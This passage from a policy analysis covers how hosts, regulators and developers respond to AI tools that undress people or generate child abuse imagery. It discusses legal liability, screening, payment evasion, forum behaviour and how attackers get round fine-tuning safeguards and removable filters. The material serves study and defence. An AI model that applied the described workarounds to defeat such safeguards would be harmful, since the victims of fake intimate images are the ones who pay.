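Paul Bouchaud, the audit's lead researcher, told WIRED that Hugging Face could easily filter what goes into and comes out of an app. Filtering is harder than that suggests, because each app, called a Space, runs its developer's own code. That code may handle pictures in an unusual way or send them to another company's server, so a single filter would not work on every Space.

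A hub can find out what an app does without reading its internal traffic, by visiting it as a user would, uploading a synthetic picture of an adult and asking for it to be undressed. On 5 August, an update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) announced a prototype that does this automatically. The researchers had run it on Hugging Face and found Spaces that could produce NCII. The company could use such a test to choose which apps to suspend until their developers added a filter, without scanning ordinary users' requests.

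France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal online content (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). The Commission said it was examining them and pointed to the Digital Services Act and the AI Act (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). It does not appear to have opened a formal case against Hugging Face over them.

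The AI Act's ban on undressing systems took effect only on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. An early case could test who is responsible for an app on Hugging Face Spaces. Hugging Face would probably argue that the developer put the app on the market. A regulator could reply that the app runs on Hugging Face's computers and that visitors reach it through Hugging Face's website.

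### When a host becomes liable

Britain, the EU and the United States all protect websites from automatic liability for what their users upload. The protection ends at different points.

In Britain, a hub that offers a CSA image-generator for download could be guilty of supplying it once section 46A is in force. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* exempts a host that did not know about the file when the user uploaded it, if the host removes it promptly after finding out, but sets no deadline in hours. The exemption depends on what the host actually knew, so it is more generous than the ignorance defence for individuals.

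Whether a hub is liable under section 66I for a tool that digitally undresses adults depends on what a reasonable person would think the hub was supplying it for. A hub with millions of unrelated files can argue that it only provides storage, but that argument is much weaker if the hub ignores a detailed complaint and keeps offering the file.

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services on which users share content to take down illegal content swiftly once they learn of it. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine services that don't up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. The Act's definition of content includes data of any kind, so weights should qualify. The Act also applies to foreign services with a significant number of British users, which makes it more useful than a criminal charge against an American hub.

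The EU's Digital Services Act similarly protects a host that does not know about illegal content and acts quickly when it finds out. Hosts must provide an easy way to report content electronically. A notice counts as knowledge if a careful host could tell from it, without detailed legal analysis, that the content is illegal. Hosts must tell uploaders why they removed their content, and all but the smallest platforms must suspend users who frequently post obviously illegal content. If the uploaders whom Transformer identified had posted files that were clearly illegal in the EU, Hugging Face would have had to consider suspending them.

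These rules help only if the file itself is illegal. A woman who reports an adapter trained on images of her face may be unable to show that it is illegal, particularly if its description does not mention sex. Even some models made for CSAM may have an uncertain legal status until member states implement the revised directive on child sexual abuse, because national laws differ and the AI Act may not cover model weights alone. A host that receives a precise notice about such a file might still keep its protection from liability, because it may be legally difficult to determine whether the file is illegal.

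American hubs have the strongest protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act 1996 prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In Zeran v America Online (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that the section protected the company even after a man told it about false and damaging posts. A hub can therefore usually ignore a complaint about a likeness adapter without losing its immunity. It would probably also rely on Section 230 if a state tried to enforce a law like Tennessee's against it for storing users' files.

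Section 230 has exceptions for federal crimes and for intellectual property. Federal law requires websites to report known apparent CSAM, but a weights file is not clearly CSAM. The intellectual property exception may be more useful to adult victims. In 2021 the Third Circuit allowed Karen Hepp, a television presenter, to sue Facebook over advertisements that used her photograph, because it treated her right to control commercial use of her likeness as intellectual property. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, limits the exception to federal rights, but most of the relevant likeness laws are state laws.

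The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires a hub to remove a fake nude of a real woman from the sample pictures on a model's page if she asks, but it doesn't require the hub to remove the model that made the picture.

Section 230 immunity is less certain for hosted apps. The law protects a website from liability for other people's information, but a court might decide that a hub helped create a fake nude if its computers generated it. The hub would argue that its user supplied the photograph and the request, and that a developer supplied the model.

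Australia puts more of the responsibility on the hub in advance. Its industry standards on child abuse material cover platforms that distribute AI models. In November 2025 the eSafety Commissioner announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns about Australians misusing hosted models. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an automated summary of the company's 2026 rules, lists a requirement that uploaders take steps to reduce the risk of misuse, but a hub still has to check whether they do.

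### Whether to screen models before publication

Removal after a complaint is slow, and every download before then creates a copy that the hub cannot delete. The model of the teenage-looking actress was available for almost five months, and Hugging Face acted only after journalists wrote about it. Screening before publication could have stopped it. It would also help women who never discover that someone has made a model of them, especially when the uploader gave the file a meaningless name.

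Opponents reply that Hugging Face is a repository and does not build nudification tools or sell them for abuse. The Next Web notes that holding it responsible for users' behaviour would also implicate the software site GitHub and every cloud provider. These opponents argue that developers should build safeguards into their models and lawmakers should punish the people who misuse them.

This argument is fairly strong for a general base model that a hub only stores, but much weaker for a Space, because the hub can switch the app off for everyone at once. Hugging Face has also accepted some responsibility. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* recognised that a host can amplify harm and said the company was taking steps to identify the highest-risk models.

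Scale is a more practical objection. Hugging Face had more than 2.9 million models and 1.5 million Spaces in July 2026, and even an accurate detector would flag many innocent files in a collection that large. But most of these models have nothing to do with pictures. In early 2025, just over 50,000 of Hugging Face's 1.2 million models (about 4%) turned text into images, according to Hawkins and colleagues. A hub could limit the closest checks to image and video models, and start with adapters made to depict particular people, apps that edit photographs, and accounts with earlier violations.

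Screening could also remove lawful models. The re-uploads 404 Media found included two models of Vladimir Putin, which people might reasonably want for satire. A moderator who could be fined heavily for missing an abusive file, but not for blocking a lawful one, will tend to block. Civitai's ban shows how broadly a company may restrict models when applying a simple rule costs less than judging each case.

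The British exemption may also discourage hubs from scanning, because it depends on what they know. If a hub scans its files, receives thousands of warnings and takes three months to review them, a prosecutor might argue that it knew about the abusive models from the first day, whereas a hub that never looked would be safe. An automatic flag that is often wrong probably does not amount to actual knowledge, but a cautious lawyer might still advise against scanning. Under the Digital Services Act, hosts do not lose their protection merely because they investigate voluntarily and in good faith. The Act also bars governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything. Britain would do well to add a similar protection for hubs that screen, with reasonable time to review warnings.

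Advance checks are therefore easiest to justify where they need few resources and mistakes are rare. Hubs can block exact copies of confirmed CSAM models, search file names for openly abusive descriptions, and test image-editing apps with a synthetic adult before listing them. None of these checks requires anyone to generate an illegal image. Determined uploaders can evade them or move to private channels, but the openly labelled files that Transformer found show that many uploaders do not try to hide.

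Hawkins and colleagues suggest that before hosting an adapter of a real person, hubs require the uploader to state whether that person consented and to provide evidence. A sex worker could then share a model of herself after confirming her identity privately. Civitai said in May 2025 that it was working with industry partners on standards for verifying consent, which might allow some likeness models to return. A consent rule would still block an adapter made to parody Putin, because he is unlikely to consent. A hub could make an exception for politicians, but the women in Transformer's second investigation included politicians, and an adapter uploaded for satire can also be used to make fake nudes.

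## Enforcement once copies have spread

Deleting a model from a hosting site does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. Each copy is identical to the original and works offline, so no company can record its use or switch it off.

People also share these files without a hub, through transfer services that delete uploads after a few days, encrypted group chats and peer-to-peer networks. In a peer-to-peer network, everyone who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others. There is no central copy to remove, but members can see one another's internet addresses, so police can join and record which addresses are sharing a known file. Police can watch an encrypted chat this way only if they have an officer or informant in the group.

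### How police would find a model

Police have no reason to look for an abusive model that someone keeps at home and tells nobody about, so most possession cases would start with an investigation into something else. In the Anderegg case, investigators found the altered image model only after Meta had reported the owner's Instagram account. British police would probably find most CSA image-generators on devices they had seized while investigating abuse images or the grooming of a child.

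A seller's records can also lead police to buyers. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes dozens of arrests that police made in early 2025 in connection with an international online community of hundreds of people dedicated to AI-generated abuse imagery. Members had paid a small sum online for access, and such payments can identify people who never shared anything themselves.

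The people caught will mostly be those who share images, pay with traceable accounts or get reported by someone they know. South Korea has also made it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes. Of the 682 suspects police caught there for deepfake sex crimes in 2024, 548 were teenagers. Teenagers may commit much of this abuse, but they also tend to target classmates, who can often guess who did it. A careful adult who collects models and never contacts anyone is much less likely to be caught.

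A possession offence would often add a charge against someone who already faces more serious ones. It would matter most when a suspect has deleted the images but kept the model. It could also catch people whom police were investigating for something unrelated. The number of convictions would depend more on how many devices police examine than on how many people have such models.

Encryption limits even these searches. British police can order a suspect to hand over a password, and refusing can lead to up to five years in prison in cases involving indecent images of children. Possessing a CSA image-generator carries the same maximum sentence, so a suspect with a large collection of abuse images may still prefer to refuse.

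### DeepNude and MrDeepfakes

The usual example of a failed withdrawal is DeepNude, an undressing program that worked only on pictures of women. Its anonymous maker sold a full version for $50. In June 2019, a day after the news site Motherboard wrote about it, the maker withdrew it, saying that people were too likely to misuse it and that some copies would surely circulate anyway. Users posted altered versions within days, and in July the software site GitHub removed copies of the code. In 2020 the research company Sensity found a bot on a messaging app, apparently built on the same software, that people had used to undress more than 100,000 women.

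DeepNude shows that a maker cannot recall a program, but it is weaker evidence about whether bans work. The maker withdrew it voluntarily after a burst of publicity, and people who reposted it had little reason to fear prosecution. Nobody knows how many more people would have used it if it had stayed on sale. The program also relied on Pix2Pix, a published image-editing method, as Qiwei and colleagues note, so another programmer could have rebuilt it even if every copy had disappeared.

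MrDeepfakes was a website where people shared sexual deepfakes, mostly of celebrities, and paid for custom ones. It opened in 2018, about a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the site did little to enforce its own rules, such as one limiting targets to well-known celebrities. The site closed in May 2025. A notice on its homepage said that a critical service provider had permanently ended its service, that data had been lost and that the site would not return (NHPR, *Major deepfake porn site shuts down*, 2025).

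A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the two events as one shock and measured what happened on three other websites. They counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 in the sections for deepfakes, then estimated how many there would have been without the shock:

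expected posts = w₁ × section 1 + w₂ × section 2 + …

Sections 1, 2 and so on cover other kinds of pornography on the same website. The researchers chose the weights, w, so that the mixture closely followed the deepfake section before the shock. Any gap between the two afterwards is the estimated effect.

| Website and section | What the researchers counted | Average weekly difference from the estimate |
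|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 |
| Site A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 |
| Site B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 |
| Site B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 |
| Site B, fakes | Posts | +17 (not significant) |
| Site B, celebrities | Posts | −65 (not significant) |
| Anonymous forum, requests | Posts | +3,294 |

To test whether such gaps could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as though the shock had affected it. The deepfake section on Site A, the AI-generated section on Site B and the request board all departed from their estimates more than any ordinary section did. The result for the request board is weaker because it had only nine others for comparison. In a sample of 1,000 threads on that board, 86% began with a request for a sexual deepfake, mostly of private individuals.

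Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the shock mainly moved activity elsewhere. Their study is good evidence that the shock did not suppress deepfakes on these three sites, but migration can explain only part of the growth. MrDeepfakes had received 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 134 a week, and the increase on Site A alone was more than five times that weekly rate. The closed site may have been busier towards the end, but most of the increase probably had another cause.

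Better image and video tools are an obvious possible cause of the increase. They would have raised posting in deepfake sections but not in the ordinary sections used for comparison, so this method would count their effect as part of the shock. Activity on Site A also began to rise in March, before either event, around the time Britain's Online Safety Act began imposing duties on websites. The study therefore does not show that closing MrDeepfakes made the problem worse. It also does not count what the closure removed, including a large archive of fake pornography that anyone could search by a woman's name.

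In June 2026 American, French and Italian authorities seized two more sites, which hosted thousands of AI-generated nudes of famous women, and made arrests, according to the OECD's *US and International Authorities Seize Deepfake Porn Sites Targeting Famous Women* (2026). Arresting the operators should make it harder to reopen the sites under new names, but nobody appears to have measured where the visitors went. Seizing an image site removes pictures from public view but doesn't affect the models that produced them.

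### Advertising, app stores and payments

In *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online extremism and abuse, traces how commercial undressing sites get customers. It found 181 websites that turned photographs of real people into sexual images. Together they averaged more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. The ten busiest received 161 million visits from December to February.

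| How visitors reached the ten busiest sites | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 84.5 million | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% |
| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% |
| Display advertising | 4.4 million | 2.7% |

YouTube sent 1.82 million of the social media visits, X 1.3 million, Reddit 691,000 and Facebook 464,000. Blocking all of these links and adverts would have stopped only about 6% of visits. That share may understate their importance, because a customer who first arrives through an advert may later return directly many times, and some "direct" visits may come from links in private messages, which traffic software often cannot trace. Search engines are a more promising target because they send seven times as many visitors as social media and can demote a whole category of results.

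Advertising rules have had little visible effect so far. Meta prohibits adverts for nude generators, yet Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted more than 25,000 on Meta's platforms in 2025. The same article found that visits to ten leading sites rose by 4% in the six months to October 2025, although San Francisco's lawsuit had helped to take several others offline. Traffic might have grown faster without these measures, so the rise does not prove that they failed.

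App stores can remove a product from sale immediately. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found undressing apps in Apple's and Google's stores in March 2026, but the same searches returned none in June. In October, the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) reported that test accounts for a 13-year-old boy could still reach 135 apps able to undress people or put them in sexual videos. Searches for "nudify" no longer worked, but terms such as "AI photo editor" did. Removed apps continued to work on phones that already had them.

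Those 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue, but these totals do not measure demand for fake nudes, since many of the apps are general editors with other uses. *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Mantzarlis, 2025) estimates that the specialised business is worth up to $36 million a year.

Payment companies could reduce the sites' income by blocking payments, but many sites have prepared for this. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue followed the payment process on 28 sites and found that some showed a familiar card page but settled the payment in cryptocurrency. Another site recruited people to collect customers' money through their own bank accounts. Both arrangements make payments harder to block, but they also add costs and leave records with more people whom police could question.

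Many of the sites share operators or suppliers. At least 12 operators in the smaller sample ran several sites each. One company supplied network services to 104 of the 181 sites, and one registrar had sold 65 of the web addresses. The institute found no sign that these companies knew what they were supporting. They could disrupt many sites at once by refusing to serve such customers. But operators can switch suppliers quickly, so the companies would have to act together and keep doing so.

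The one fairly clear measured effect came from a seller's own decision. Medeiros and colleagues found 3,683 Reddit posts and comments that mentioned commercial undressing apps, two thirds of them with links that earned the poster credits. In October 2025 the seller of the most-mentioned app reserved the right to cancel those credits. Promotion of the app fell sharply, and most later mentions were complaints about lost credits. Some promoters moved to other apps, but people who advertise for small rewards seem likely to stop when the rewards end.

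### Skill, motive and deterrence on the forums

None of these commercial controls affects someone who runs a free model at home. Medeiros and colleagues studied such users by collecting 282,154 posts from an anonymous forum. Two researchers labelled 400 posts by hand, then used them to train a program that labelled the rest. When tested on 200 new posts, the program scored 0.92 out of 1 for identifying the tools mentioned and 0.85 for the poster's role, but only 0.68 for what the poster was doing.

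Only 62 of 17,702 requests, about 0.4%, received a reply with a picture or a tool. The true rate is probably higher, because this figure depends on the least reliable labels and some people may have replied privately. Three quarters of the requests for resources were for ones that let people generate images themselves, most often adapters.

A small group of users, who wrote 1.3% of the posts, taught the others. Medeiros and colleagues could follow only the few people who used a consistent name. Of 172 such users who posted fake images, 71 had started in another role, and 40 of those 71 had exchanged messages with a teacher first. The researchers treat the teachers as a promising target for the law. That is plausible, but keen users may talk to everyone, including teachers, and might have learned anyway. It would help to know how often users who never made images had also talked to a teacher.

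The forum study has little evidence on why people make these images. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined motives in a separate collection of about 110,000 posts from more than 30 platforms. Some users wanted sexual pictures of people they knew. Others wanted to humiliate someone, including one who hoped a teacher would lose her job. People who fulfilled requests enjoyed the admiration of other users, who called them "wizards". Cutting off payments will not discourage someone who makes these images for status or revenge.

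When one user asked whether anyone had been arrested under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, another replied that nobody had. A third said they preferred encrypted groups because the law did not technically cover them. This indifference to the Act is weak evidence that a ban on models would fail, since the Act does not cover making images or sharing adapters. The study also began in June 2025, after the Act became law, so it would have missed anyone the Act had already deterred from posting.

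On the same forum, mentions of models and other tools rose in July and August 2025, after the hub Civitai banned models of real people, and then fell back. Some users evidently looked for new sources after the ban.

### How much removal reduces access

A simple calculation shows why removal can be worthwhile even when most users find a way round it. Let h be the share of downloads that pass through one hub, and s the share of blocked users who find the file elsewhere. If the hub removes the file, the fall in access is

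h × (1 − s)

Suppose 90% of downloads pass through the hub and 60% of the people it blocks find another source. Out of 100 people who want the file, the hub blocks 90. Of these, 54 get it elsewhere and 36 do not, so access falls by 36%. These numbers are invented, and the next table shows the result for other values.

| Share of downloads through the hub | 30% find another source | 60% find another source | 90% find another source |
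|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 20% | 5% |
| 70% | 49% | 28% | 7% |
| 90% | 63% | 36% | 9% |

In the 36% example, raising the hub's share by ten percentage points adds four points to the reduction, while lowering the share of people who find another source by ten points adds nine. Making copies harder to find elsewhere is therefore more useful here than targeting an even bigger hub. If 36 of the 54 people who found another source had used a second hub that also removed the file, and 60% of those 36 had then found a third source, the reduction would rise to about 50%.

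The calculation covers only new downloads. If 1,000 people already have the file and 100 more get it each month, a 36% cut in new downloads leaves 1,768 holders after a year instead of 2,200, about 20% fewer. Removal therefore matters much more when it happens early, before many people have the file.

It also treats every user alike. If the 36 people who give up would have made one picture each, and the 64 who persist make ten each, the number of pictures falls from 676 to 640, or about 5%. Removal is therefore likely to achieve little if determined users make most of this imagery.

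Qiwei and colleagues believe that casual abusers, such as teenagers and former partners, account for a significant part of the harassment and lack the skill to get round obstacles. Counting victims would support their view more than counting pictures, because a boy who makes a single fake nude of a classmate has harmed her, while a collector may make a thousand pictures of the same actress. Nobody has good figures for either group. Users of models made to depict child abuse often belong to organised communities, so the share who find another source is probably higher than for undressing tools.

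### Safeguards in base models

Another approach is to make base models harder to adapt. Few organisations release capable base models, so there are far fewer developers to persuade than users to catch. Kamachee and colleagues found ten families of open video models with more than 10,000 monthly downloads. One family accounted for 94% of the explicit AI videos on Civitai that they could count and 91% of the other videos, so its general popularity explains most of its share of the explicit ones. On Reddit, however, it made up 40% of mentions in explicit groups and 16% in ordinary ones.

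Kamachee and colleagues compare two image models from 2022. OpenAI removed explicit pictures from DALL-E 2's training data, filtered prompts and results, and kept the weights on its own servers. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on poorly filtered web pictures and published the weights with a filter that users could easily switch off. People soon used Stable Diffusion to build tools for making fake nudes, while the researchers know of no similar large-scale use of DALL-E 2. The comparison is persuasive about the two releases as a whole, but it cannot show how much the cleaner training data contributed, because nobody outside OpenAI could fine-tune DALL-E 2.

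Filtering training data is the only one of these protections that a user cannot turn off, but someone can still teach the model what the filter removed. Work by Creţu and colleagues suggests that this takes little effort for a simple visual concept. Filtering can also drive users away. Stability AI removed explicit pictures from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. Many users complained that the new version drew people badly and stayed with the older one, and the company loosened the filter within weeks.

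Other safeguards aim to make a model resist fine-tuning. The developer simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on unwanted material and measuring how well it learns, then changes the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would work less well. The developer repeats this many times while keeping the model good at ordinary pictures. An attacker may get around the safeguard by training for longer or using settings the developer didn't test. The developer would also have to use a lawful substitute for abuse images in the simulations.

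The best results so far in making models resist harmful fine-tuning come from language models. In 2025 a team that included Stephen Casper removed text about biological weapons from a model's training data, and the model then resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text. This is encouraging but may not apply to image models, because an expert subject contains many facts to relearn, while an adapter can capture a person's likeness from about 20 pictures.

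Qiwei and colleagues are sceptical of common safeguards because filters and methods that erase a concept from a model depend on the cooperation of whoever runs it. They would allow only vetted researchers to access models that can copy a person's likeness from a few photographs or are especially good at inpainting. This would be more effective than a filter that users can remove, but it would deny the weights to artists and small companies, and one leak could undo it. They also examined 39 widely cited papers on defences against deepfakes and found that none presented a method designed for fake intimate imagery. Better protection may be possible, since few researchers have tried to develop it.

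Safeguards in new models do not affect old ones, which people can keep using indefinitely. For still images, the existing open models are already good enough for abuse, so safeguards in new models would bring little benefit. They are more promising for video, where models are still improving quickly. If the next generation were much better and much harder to adapt, some abusers would be left with visibly worse tools. Kamachee and colleagues accept that no defence is perfect but argue that developers' decisions will affect how easy this abuse is in future. That strengthens the case for making developers assess the risk before release.

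### Makers and sellers abroad

Only about 2% of visits to the ten busiest undressing sites (3.1 million of 161 million) came from the United Kingdom. An operator who blocked British visitors to avoid prosecution would lose few customers, so getting operators to do this is a realistic aim. Blocking would not protect women elsewhere, or women in Britain whose photographs someone uploads from abroad.

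Operators also divide their businesses between countries. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue describes a leading site that was registered in Belize and at a residential address in England, with terms of service governed by Estonian law. One company collected the money and another provided the service. The English registration may give British police someone to question. But none of the 14 companies the institute identified was registered solely in a country with transparent ownership rules.

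Section 66I, the British offence on undressing tools, is hard to enforce against a foreign operator who never enters the country. Most extradition treaties require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and many countries do not criminalise supplying these tools. That requirement should be easier to meet for models made to generate child abuse imagery, especially once EU members have implemented the revised directive.

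Regulators can sometimes act without an arrest. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment and advertising companies to stop serving a website, or internet providers to block it. In November 2025, Ofcom fined the operator of one undressing site £50,000 for having no proper age checks. The following April, only two of the 163 undressing sites that the institute could reach from Britain had proper age checks.

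These powers work only against a website or a business. If a hobbyist abroad shares an adapter through an encrypted chat, British police may realistically be able to reach only the person who downloads it in Britain. Once section 46A is in force, they can charge that person with possession, but only if the adapter was made to generate images of child sexual abuse.
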